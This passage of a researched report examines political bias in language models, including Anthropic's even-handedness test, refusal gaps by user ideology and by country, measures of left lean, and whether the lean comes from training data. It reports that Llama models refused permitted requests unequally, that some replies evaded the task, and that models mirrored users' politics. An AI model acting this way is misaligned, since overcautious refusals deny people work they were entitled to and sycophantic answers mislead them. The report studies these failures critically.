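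The choice of grader also affected the results, most of all for Llama 4. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the replies to a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs in the test are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.55 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.76 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

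In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between the two graders' results for even-handedness is the one for Llama 4. Anthropic went through the replies by hand and found two kinds of case in which GPT-5 passed a pair and Claude failed it:

- One reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the task. It might only observe that the issue is complex and that people disagree about it.
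- Both replies were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, more evidence or a clearer structure.

The vague reply is an evasion, so a pair in which only one side gets it is in effect an unequal refusal. A test of even-handedness is also supposed to catch differences in quality. In both kinds of case, Claude's stricter verdict seems closer to the definition, though reasonable people could disagree about how large a difference in quality should count. The two graders' verdicts may also have differed for a technical reason. GPT-5's verdict was the option it output, while Anthropic used Claude's underlying probabilities, so the two cut-offs could not match perfectly.

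A more lenient grader would therefore give Llama 4 a score above 66%, but probably still a low one. Across the models, the two graders' scores for even-handedness had a correlation of 0.86. Claude scored Llama 4 so far from the other five models that a correlation this high would be unlikely if GPT-5 had placed it in the middle of the group. Both graders very likely put Llama 4 below average, but by different amounts.

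The test also covers only US politics and only the first reply in a conversation. It weights every topic equally, whether or not voters care about it, and the model's answers vary from run to run. None of these limitations seems likely to produce a 23-point gap, but Llama 4 could do better or worse on another country's politics.

### The same question from different users

Anthropic's pairs vary the request, but a model can also treat people unequally when they ask the same thing. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by placing a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, in 2,700 combinations. The questions came from national election surveys in the US, the UK and Australia, and the model had to answer on a five-point scale.

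Llama 4 Scout refused 7.8% of these prompts at the first attempt. It refused conservative users more than four times as often as liberal ones:

| Model | Liberal users | Neutral users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

Each conservative user in this experiment has a liberal counterpart with the same race, gender, age and education, so the refusal rates limit the share of pairs that Scout could have treated unequally. That share is at least 10.4%, the difference between the two rates, and at most 16.6%, their sum. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the rate of unequal refusals that Meta reported, though the tests are very different, and Meta did not mention telling the model who was asking. It is hard to justify declining to rate a policy for conservatives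 but rating it for liberals, even on abortion, the topic Scout refused most, where many people would think it proper for a model to decline.

The two Llama models are also a real example of refusals falling without a matching gain in fairness. Scout refused far less than Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 29.7% overall. The gap between conservative and liberal users narrowed from 13.4 to 10.4 percentage points, but the ratio between their refusal rates grew. Llama 3.1 8B was 1.6 times as likely to refuse conservatives as liberals, and Scout was 4.4 times as likely. This is only weak evidence about Meta's progress between generations, because Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than Scout and is not the Llama 3.3 model that Meta used for its comparison.

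Refusal rates also varied by race, but not in a consistent direction. Scout refused users described as White most often (11.9%), followed closely by Indigenous users (11.2%). Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43%), but its 27% rate for White users was the second-lowest of ten groups. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not identify the causes. Large gaps are avoidable, since the other open-weight models for which they analysed biographies refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%, with no gap of five percentage points or more on any attribute.

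When the models did answer, they tended to move towards the user's side, which the researchers call "ideological mimicry". On the five-point scale, Scout's answers to liberal and conservative users were 1.12 points apart on average. Wording had a similar effect even when the prompt included no user biography. When the researchers swapped politically associated phrases, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", Scout's answers moved towards the side that uses the new phrase, by an average of 1.27 points in multiple-choice answers and 0.82 points in open-ended ones. Across the seven open-weight models, such swaps reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of cases.

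Tests of even-handedness that use opposing requests can miss mimicry. A model that agreed warmly with every user could score very well on Anthropic's test, because it would write equally good essays for both sides. That is fine when both users have asked for essays. But when they have asked the same factual or policy question, equal treatment would seem to require roughly the same answer, and a model that mimics its users gives them different ones.

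It is not always clear which requests count as matching. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) measures an "asymmetric refusal rate" by swapping the identities in 44 pairs. It reports gaps of more than 20% for pairs such as White and Black, wealthy and poor, and straight and gay. Some people would call these gaps a double standard, but others would say that a rich person's joke about the poor is not equivalent to a poor person's joke about the rich, so a model has no reason to treat them alike. Comparing refusal rates cannot settle this disagreement, because the comparison assumes that the two requests deserve the same response.

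### Critics of different governments

The Oversight Board's study applied the same idea to criticism of governments. The ten models it tested refused 34% of requests for flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in countries that enforce laws against such criticism, and 14% of those about permissive countries. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, but it is entirely above 1, the value for equal odds.

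The Meta model in the study was the standard chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which the Board accessed through Google's cloud service. It was neither Scout nor the experimental version that Meta entered on the public leaderboard. The Board's report gives inconsistent refusal rates for some of the other companies' models, but not for Maverick. With equal numbers of requests in each group, Maverick's rates of 30% and 0% make an overall refusal rate of 15%, for which the ceiling on unequal refusals is 30%. Maverick reached the ceiling, so every one of its refusals fell on critics of the restrictive governments. (Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but had no role in the research.)

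The Board used a generic system prompt, and Meta's suggested prompt might have reduced the 30%. Even so, the result shows that a model can look balanced in a test of American politics and still treat requests very unequally elsewhere. Maverick wrote flyers against both Donald Trump and King Charles, so a test confined to the US and the UK would have missed this inequality.

Maverick answered differently about the two groups of governments, but a count of refusals would not show this because the model almost never refused to give a yes-or-no opinion. It advised against supporting any of the restrictive governments and often recommended supporting the permissive ones, citing human rights and civic duty. Yet it also told users there were no good reasons to protest against various leaders and institutions in all five restrictive jurisdictions, including Xi Jinping and the House of Saud.

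Some of this difference may be sensible. Protesting is more dangerous in China than in Chile, and when the ten models advised against protests in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. But the question was whether there were good reasons to protest, and people can still have a grievance when protesting is dangerous. There is even less reason to treat the flyers differently, since the requests came from Australia, where it is legal to criticise either kind of government.

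*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reached a different conclusion with older models, including Llama 3.1. It found that models refused politically sensitive content that had hardly any malicious intent, but that the country in question had no effect on refusals. Both results may hold, because the effect seems to depend on the type of request. The Oversight Board found a gap between restrictive and permissive jurisdictions only for flyers and poems. Refusal rates were identical for opinions and nearly identical for content that justified or satirised violence (92% for restrictive jurisdictions and 94% for permissive ones).

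## Political lean, its measurement and its causes

A model that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty would pass a test of even-handedness, but it has a political lean if it recommends abolition whenever a user asks what the law should be. In April 2025, Meta claimed that all leading models have leaned left, that internet training data is the reason, and that Llama 4 gives strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3. The evidence broadly supports the first claim. It supports only part of the second, because post-training also seems to move models to the left, and nobody outside Meta can check the third.

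### Four kinds of measurement

Researchers measure at least four different things under the name of lean:

- Questionnaire answers. The model reads a statement such as "taxes on the rich are too low" and has to pick an option, usually on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
- Stance in free text. The model answers an ordinary question in its own words, and a person or a grader model judges which side the text supports.
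- Perceived slant. Ordinary readers say which side an answer seems to favour. This is the lean that people see, whatever other tests show.
- Distance from a chosen centre. Researchers compare the model's positions with those of voters, experts or political parties. A model that endorses tax-funded health care for everyone is near the centre in Britain and well to the left in the United States.

Different ways of measuring political lean can give different results for the same model. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements, and it tied for the furthest left of six models. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked the same model to place itself on a dozen ideology scales and found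 no measurable lean. In a study described below, American readers judged answers from 24 models and rated Google's as the closest to neutral.

Partly for this reason, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoid the term "political bias" in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Bias normally means a deviation from a correct value, and they point out that nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to supply one. Neuman and colleagues also object to the term, but they argue that a model that puts more weight on fairness than on authority has different principles, not a prejudice. Meta's goal of removing bias from its models assumes a neutral point, which Meta has not specified.

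### Do all leading models lean left?

Most language models give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, and most of the models scored left of centre. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that compares a voter's answers with the positions of German political parties, and found that the models favoured left-leaning parties. The effect was strongest in larger models and varied with the language of the prompt.

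Other methods give similar results. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined four of them. He compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the models' policy recommendations, scored how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political orientation tests. On the combined score, all the ordinary conversational models were left of centre. The vocabulary comparison is probably the weakest of the four because, as Rozado says, phrases that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than phrases that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget".

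"All" is still too strong a word. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) cites a study of 43 models in which 76% preferred the Democrat in the 2024 US presidential race, so about ten did not. Meta's own Llama was an earlier exception. According to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), researchers found in 2023 that Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models they tested, while ChatGPT gave the most left-leaning ones. The researchers, Shangbin Feng and colleagues, tested the first LLaMA, a base model that had only been through pre-training, so the comparison with ChatGPT was not like for like. Even so, the result does not fit Meta's statement that leading models "historically have leaned left".

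The lean also varies by issue. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models' responses to bills, court cases and survey questions with those of members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and American voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strong positions cancelled out. The same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a study of how models respond to arguments on contentious issues, found that every model except Claude Opus 4 consistently called Ronald Reagan an effective president, a view not usually associated with the left.

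Counting strongly slanted answers, as Meta did, has an advantage over averaging the lean of all answers. If half of a model's answers are strongly left-wing and half are strongly right-wing, its average lean is zero, but the count would show that the answers are slanted.

The lean is not clearly fading as models improve. *POW* (2025), an audit of the range of positions models will argue for, reports that earlier models were closer to the centre and later models from most providers were further left and more liberal. The later models would also express a wider range of positions, so a developer can widen what a model will argue for without moving its default answer towards the centre.

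### How far to trust the questionnaires

The results of a questionnaire depend on how the researcher asks the questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that most had forced the model to choose one of the test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing, with paraphrases of the statements, and when they could reply in their own words. The last change probably matters most, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of answers.

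A model's score on a political questionnaire may also be a poor predictor of how it does other tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no significant relationship between models' scores on such tests and their errors in a classification task.

Still, it is unlikely that wording alone produces the lean. Törnberg and Schimmel used three questionnaires, with more than 1,600 questions between them, and all six of their models leaned left on every one. The Political Compass Test is even tilted in the opposite direction. By their count, 36 of its statements are right-wing, 20 are left-wing and 6 are neither. On their scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), "agree" is worth one point in the direction of the statement. A model that answered "agree" to everything would therefore score:

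(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26

A habit of agreeing would move a model to the right on this test, but the models came out on the left anyway.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' political answers changed greatly with the user's stated politics. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time when the prompt did not introduce the user. This fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%, a much smaller shift. For the conservative user, Llama 4 Maverick was one of five models that moved from the left half of the Political Compass Test to the right half.

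Some researchers think that part of the lean in earlier studies is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. When they asked the models to describe the likely author of a plain survey question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. On this view, the models lean left in tests partly because they respond as if a left-leaning academic is testing them.

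This is probably true to some extent, but another of Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggests that the effect is modest. When they introduced the user as an "ordinary American" or as a retiree filling in a postal survey, answers to the 30 most partisan questions moved to the right by only 0.03 to 0.04 on their measure of distance from Democrats' answers, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. So an ordinary user who doesn't mention politics would probably get most of the same lean as a researcher. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may have contributed, but argue that it can't be the only explanation.

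Developers therefore cannot describe a model's lean with one number. A model that scores close to zero with neutral prompts might still agree with the left when a progressive asks and with the right when a conservative does. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found similar mimicry in Llama 4 Scout.

### Where Llama 4 falls

Törnberg and Schimmel tested Llama 4 Maverick, and Neuman and colleagues tested Meta AI, which they list as running on Llama 4. Both found a smaller lean than in most competing models:

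| Test | Llama 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, −2 to +2 (Törnberg and Schimmel) | −0.42 | −1.23 to −1.10 |
| Pew Ideology Index, −10 to +10 (Neuman and colleagues) | 0 | all left of 0 |
| Average of a dozen ideology measures (Neuman and colleagues) | "modest" lean | from no lean (Gemini) to the largest (ChatGPT and Perplexity) |

On the Political Compass Test, Maverick's lean was just over a third the size of the other models'. This fits Meta's claim of progress, but neither comparison includes Llama 3.3, so it is unclear whether the lean fell from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4.

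There are also reasons to doubt that Maverick is so different from its competitors. Part of its score on the Political Compass Test might come from agreeing with more statements. When Törnberg and Schimmel compared the models with real voters, the gap largely disappeared. Each of the six models was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of 1,540 survey questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones. These ranges are narrow, so by this measure Maverick can't be much less left-leaning than the rest.

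The zero on the Pew index is also weaker evidence of neutrality than it appears. The index has ten questions with two options each, so a zero would normally mean five liberal answers and five conservative ones. But a user who asked only about immigration or only about welfare could still get a one-sided answer.

### What American readers see

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford measured the political slant that Americans perceive in language models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans compare the answers head to head without being told which models wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

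*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a slant, though Republicans perceived a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

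One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. They saw less slant in the answer from a Google model, which gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no consensus. Leaving things out can therefore slant an answer, even if everything in it is true.

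The study is good evidence for Meta's premise because people other than conservatives reached the same verdict. But it contradicts the word "all", since two companies' models were close to neutral on average. Harrison's account gives no separate result for Meta.

The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Readers perceived less slant in these answers and trusted them more. Republicans' perceptions of slant changed the most. This suggests that a developer could reduce perceived slant by adding just a sentence to the system prompt.

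Perceived slant has limits as a target because readers can see slant in an accurate answer and miss it in one that fits their own assumptions. Hall accepts that facts or principles may have to outweigh readers' perceptions on some questions. He also argues that neutral answers can favour the status quo.

But in *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that the usual alternative is worse. He reports that grader models' ratings of slant often differ from those of readers, and he objects to companies using their own models to grade themselves. If Meta used a grader model for its "strong political lean" result, the answers it counted may not be the ones that users would find slanted. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.)

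### OpenAI's five-part measure

The measure that OpenAI published in October 2025 is the most detailed public account of how a developer scores political lean in free text. Besides political refusals and asymmetric coverage, it includes three faults in the way a model talks to people:

- User invalidation. The model dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
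- User escalation. The model repeats and amplifies the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression. The model presents a political opinion as its own.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question on the US border with Mexico is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded every reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

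Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a score of 0.1 is closer to the ideal than it might seem. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

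This measure reflects how well the model behaves towards a user more than where it stands politically. A model that amplified every user's anger would score badly without leaning to either side, so the overall score cannot confirm or refute Meta's claim that models lean left. In addition, OpenAI tested only its own models.

OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias, but most responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, a figure invented for illustration, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

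Even with these weaknesses, outsiders can judge OpenAI's result much better than Meta's, because OpenAI published its definitions, sample questions, a simplified version of its grading instructions and its scores. A reader who disagrees with the rule on scare quotes, for example, can still know what the 30% refers to.

### "Half the rate" and "comparable to Grok"

Meta did not publish the rates of strongly slanted answers behind its claim of a halving, so the improvement could be large or tiny. A fall from 2% to 1% might even be due to chance. On a test of 500 questions, for example, it would mean that Llama 3.3 gave ten such answers and Llama 4 gave five. If two equally slanted models gave 15 between them, the newer one would give five or fewer about 15% of the time. A fall from 20% to 10% on the same test, or from 100 answers to 50, would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

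A halving can also make a fairly small change sound large. Suppose a model's answers form a bell curve from left to right, and Meta counts everything beyond some point on the left as a strong lean. The curve has to move right by 0.44 standard deviations to cut the share beyond that point from 20% to 10%, but by only 0.27 to cut it from 2% to 1%. Llama 4's typical answer could therefore lean left nearly as much as Llama 3.3's, even though the share of strongly slanted answers had halved.

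The meaning of Meta's other comparison, with Grok, depends on how slant is measured. On Rozado's combined score in January 2025, Grok was among the least slanted models, though still left of centre. But a few months later, American readers ranked xAI second for left-leaning slant. When Hall and his colleagues repeated the study with models released by late summer, readers rated Grok the furthest left of the major models. Differences between the versions of Grok may explain some of the disagreement. Matching Grok is a reasonably good result if Meta's measure resembles Rozado's, but if it resembles readers' ratings, Llama 4 may be about as slanted as the most slanted of its competitors.

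### Is internet data responsible?

Meta has not published its training data, so the best evidence on this explanation comes from models whose developers have published theirs. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three such models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

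| Data (model) | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
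| Preference pairs (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The pre-training rows support Meta. Only about one document in 20 is political in this sense, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. The researchers also compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The models' positions tended to match those in their training documents, with a correlation of 0.88. This pattern was already present in most of the base models, before they were trained as assistants.

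A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the documents caused the positions, but there is some experimental evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov credit Feng and colleagues with showing that pre-training on politically slanted texts meaningfully shifts a model's output. The classifier was a language model and may lean left itself, but when Ceron and colleagues checked it against human labels, it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. That gives no reason to think it exaggerated the imbalance.

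However, the imbalance was much larger in the post-training data, where OLMo 3's example answers contained more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. A developer also controls that data far more directly than it controls the internet.

Comparisons of base models with finished assistants also suggest that post-training adds to the lean. In Rozado's study, base models leaned left only mildly in their vocabulary, policy recommendations and comments on public figures, while conversational models leaned further left. Neuman and colleagues compared pairs of base and fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean.

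Researchers agree less about where base models start. The base models Rozado tested scored close to the centre on political orientation tests, but this is weak evidence that pre-training is neutral, because base models often answer such tests incoherently and random answers average out near the centre. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that base models were further to the right and moved left with fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that internet text alone causes the left lean. They studied an earlier generation of models, and the answer may well differ between base models.

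### Reward models and truthfulness

Post-training could add political lean through reward models, which score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning and so make the kinds of answers they favour more common. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models with 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available models, which their developers had trained on people's preferences between answers, all gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements.

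Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in new reward models trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. They chose this training because human preferences could have introduced the lean if the people who supplied them leaned left. They used four sets of facts, covering science, everyday knowledge and similar subjects, and three sizes of base model, and removed the few items with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size, the reward model still preferred left-leaning statements on average.

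The study doesn't show that left-wing views are more accurate, because many of the statements express values, which scientific facts can't settle. The results also varied a lot by topic, with the truth-trained models preferring the left-leaning side on labour unions and renewable energy but the right-leaning side on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues checked whether true and left-leaning statements merely share a writing style, and found that style explained little except in the set of facts they had generated with language models.

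Another possibility is that the lean came from pre-training. All 12 reward models started as versions of Pythia, which was trained on The Pile. Left-leaning documents in The Pile outnumber right-leaning ones by more than two to one, according to Ceron and colleagues. If factual and left-leaning texts often appear in the same kinds of sources, a model could learn to associate them during pre-training, and training on truthfulness might then strengthen both. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat pre-training and post-training as separate causes whose effects add up.

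### What each cause would mean for a remedy

If the problem lies in the pre-training data, the direct remedy is to change the mix of documents and train again, which is expensive. Ordinary differences in curation may not be enough, because Ceron and colleagues found very similar political positions across pre-training collections that different organisations had assembled. A developer would probably have to select documents for their politics. It would then have to decide on the right mix, and there is no particular reason to think that equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would produce equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning answers.

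If post-training adds the lean, correcting it takes much less work. A developer can rewrite the example answers, change the guidelines for the people who compare answers, or test its reward model on paired political statements before using it. The truthfulness result complicates this, because if training a model to be accurate also moves it to the left on some topics, pushing it back could make it less accurate on those topics. A developer would need to check for this.

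If sycophancy produces part of the lean, moving the model's average position to the right won't help much. The developer would have to train it to give the same substantive answer to a progressive and a conservative.

Fine-tuning can outweigh a political lean that a model acquired earlier in training. Rozado's comparison included RightwingGPT, a model fine-tuned on right-leaning material, and its policy recommendations were mostly right-leaning. So even if Meta is right that the lean comes from internet training data, it could have made all its changes to Llama 4's lean in post-training, and it may have done so.

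Because Llama 4's weights are open, Meta can't guarantee the model's political lean. A deployer can fine-tune it to the left or right, or leave out a system prompt that asks for neutrality. The sources a deployer connects to the model can also affect its lean. Triedman and Shmatikov gave models arguments from authoritative sources on 107 contentious issues and found that these could easily change a model's stance. An assistant that searches the web may take on the lean of whatever it retrieves.

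### Meta's claim about Muse Spark

Meta's claim that Muse Spark is "at the frontier" in avoiding ideological bias is even harder to assess. It presumably means that Muse Spark is about as good as the best competing models, but Meta did not name them or say how slanted they are. In its post of 8 April 2026, Meta said it had changed its method by turning its guidelines, including those on handling different viewpoints, into testable principles and training the model on the reasons behind them.

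The same post said that a forthcoming safety report would detail "all of our evaluation results". Meta's 158-page *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists no section on political or ideological balance in its table of contents. Its two summary scorecards compare Muse Spark with competing models on subjects from biological risk to sycophancy, but have no row for political lean. In its summary of content safety, Meta says it does not provide quantitative results, and discusses two categories as examples, suicide and self-harm, and violent crime.

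A section on values comes closest to the subject. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could predict which of several answers people in five countries would prefer, given their demographics and some of their earlier choices. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This measures how well the model can adapt to different people, not whether it favours a political side.

The sycophancy results may be more relevant. Muse Spark had a sycophancy rate of 62.9% on Meta's internal test, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4 and 51.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 50.1% in the finished Meta AI product with thinking mode on. These figures are not specific to politics, but if Muse Spark is also sycophantic on political questions, it could look balanced when tested with neutral questions and still give a declared conservative and a declared progressive quite different answers.

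## Presenting both sides and staying accurate

A model with no political lean can still mislead people, for example by telling them that doctors are split on whether vaccines cause autism. Meta wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and to respond to different viewpoints "without passing judgment". That is a good way to answer many political questions, but when the evidence clearly favours one side, it can lead to false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when they are not.

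### Four goals in one

Meta's ideal combines at least four goals:

- Having no stance. The model does not say which side is right.
- Equal coverage. Each side gets about the same space and effort.
- Fair description. The model states each position in terms that its holders would accept.
- Accuracy. The model reports what the evidence supports, and how strongly.

People use "neutrality" loosely for all of these. Here it means having no stance, and "balance" means equal coverage.

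An answer is neutral but unbalanced if the model lists six arguments for abolishing the death penalty and one for keeping it, then declines to pick a side. Even a balanced answer can describe one side unfairly, for example by giving both sides of the immigration debate equal space but explaining support for border controls as fear of foreigners.

The Ideological Turing Test, which Anthropic wants Claude to pass, is a well-known test of fair description. A model passes if it describes each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support". A model can do this and stay accurate. For example, it can explain why some parents distrust vaccines, in words those parents would use, and then say that the evidence contradicts them. Accuracy does conflict with the other two goals, because a model that reports strong evidence will sometimes have to say that one side is wrong and will have more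 to say for the other.

### The argument for presenting both sides

Meta did not spell out its reasoning, but the argument is presumably something like this:

1. Some questions are contentious.
2. On contentious questions, a model should not favour one view.
3. So on contentious questions, a model should present both sides.

If "contentious" only means that people disagree, the first premise is obviously true, but the second is hard to accept, since people also disagree about whether the Earth is flat. The second premise is much more plausible if "contentious" means that reasonable people still disagree once they know the evidence. But then a loud public argument is not enough to make a question contentious, so someone has to check each question.

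The conclusion also doesn't quite follow, because a model that refuses to discuss a question favours no view either, and presenting only two views when there are more favours those two.

Abortion best fits the argument for presenting both sides. Two people can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus and how to weigh it against a woman's claim over her own body. No study could settle that, so it seems right for a model to set out the positions and leave the decision to the user. But some questions about abortion are factual. If someone asks whether abortion causes breast cancer, the model should say it doesn't, because a survey of opinions would be false balance.

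Much of the dispute over the minimum wage is about evidence. Economists disagree about how many jobs a moderate increase eliminates, and the number probably depends on local wages. An accurate answer has to report this disagreement, so accuracy and balance mostly require the same thing here. But it would be inaccurate to give equal weight to the claim that a minimum wage of $100 an hour would eliminate no jobs, because hardly any economist would say that.

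Climate change is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. The evidence that human activity is the main cause of recent warming is overwhelming, but in some countries the question still divides voters by party. A model should state the cause plainly. It can then be balanced about what to do, because the choice between a carbon tax, subsidies and adaptation depends partly on values and on uncertain forecasts.

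Questions about the cause of global warming also make political lean harder to measure. In the United States, an accurate answer is closer to what most Democrats believe than to what many Republicans believe. If a grader model treats agreement with one party as a lean, it will penalise the accurate answer, and a developer who trains on those scores could make its own model less accurate. Meta did not say how its test handled such questions.

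Many questions have more than two sides. For example, the law could ban cannabis, allow it only as medicine, decriminalise possession, license private shops or give the state a monopoly on sales. A model that presents "both sides" has to choose two of these, and its choice affects what looks moderate. Decriminalising possession looks like a compromise between a ban and private shops, but it looks strict if private shops are the only alternative.

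### Who decides that a question is contentious?

A developer could use public disagreement as the test. Polls can measure this easily, and the developer doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. But a large enough campaign could make a settled question count as open. Answers to factual questions would also depend on where the user lives, because evolution, for example, is far more controversial in some countries than in others.

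Expert disagreement is a better test for factual questions, but experts have no special authority on values. An obstetrician knows more about pregnancy than most voters do, but that doesn't make her a better judge of when abortion should be legal. Experts can also be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a model that deferred to the profession in 1970 would have told gay users that they were ill. This is a reason for a model to describe the evidence and its strength as well as what experts believe, though not to give every minority view equal space.

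The choice of test can make a large difference to how much coverage a position gets. Suppose 40% of the public and 2% of the relevant experts hold a position. It would get half of the answer under equal coverage, 40% under coverage in proportion to public support, 2% under coverage in proportion to expert support, and 21% under a simple average of the last two.

In practice, the developer decides, with advice from people it chooses. OpenAI says it does not have all the answers on contentious questions, and it collects public views on how its models should behave by default through a research effort called "collective alignment". Meta took on a conservative activist, Robby Starbuck, as an adviser on political bias in its AI. According to Hotspots Magazine, this was part of the settlement of a lawsuit he brought after Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.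 His complaint was legitimate, but it was about accuracy rather than political bias. An adviser from one side of politics may well notice slant that Meta's staff miss, but he is unlikely to notice all of it. LGBTQ advocates objected strongly to his appointment.

### Llama 4 and conversion therapy

GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, made the best-known complaint about how Llama 4 handles "both sides". The complaint concerns conversion therapy, the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. All major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned the practice.

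Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*, that Meta's announcement about presenting both sides had struck her team as a red flag. In April 2025, they tested Llama 4 by asking it for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction", a phrase used both by promoters of conversion therapy and by people struggling with their sexuality. The first answer called conversion therapy harmful and recommended sources of support such as the Trevor Project, a charity for young LGBTQ people.

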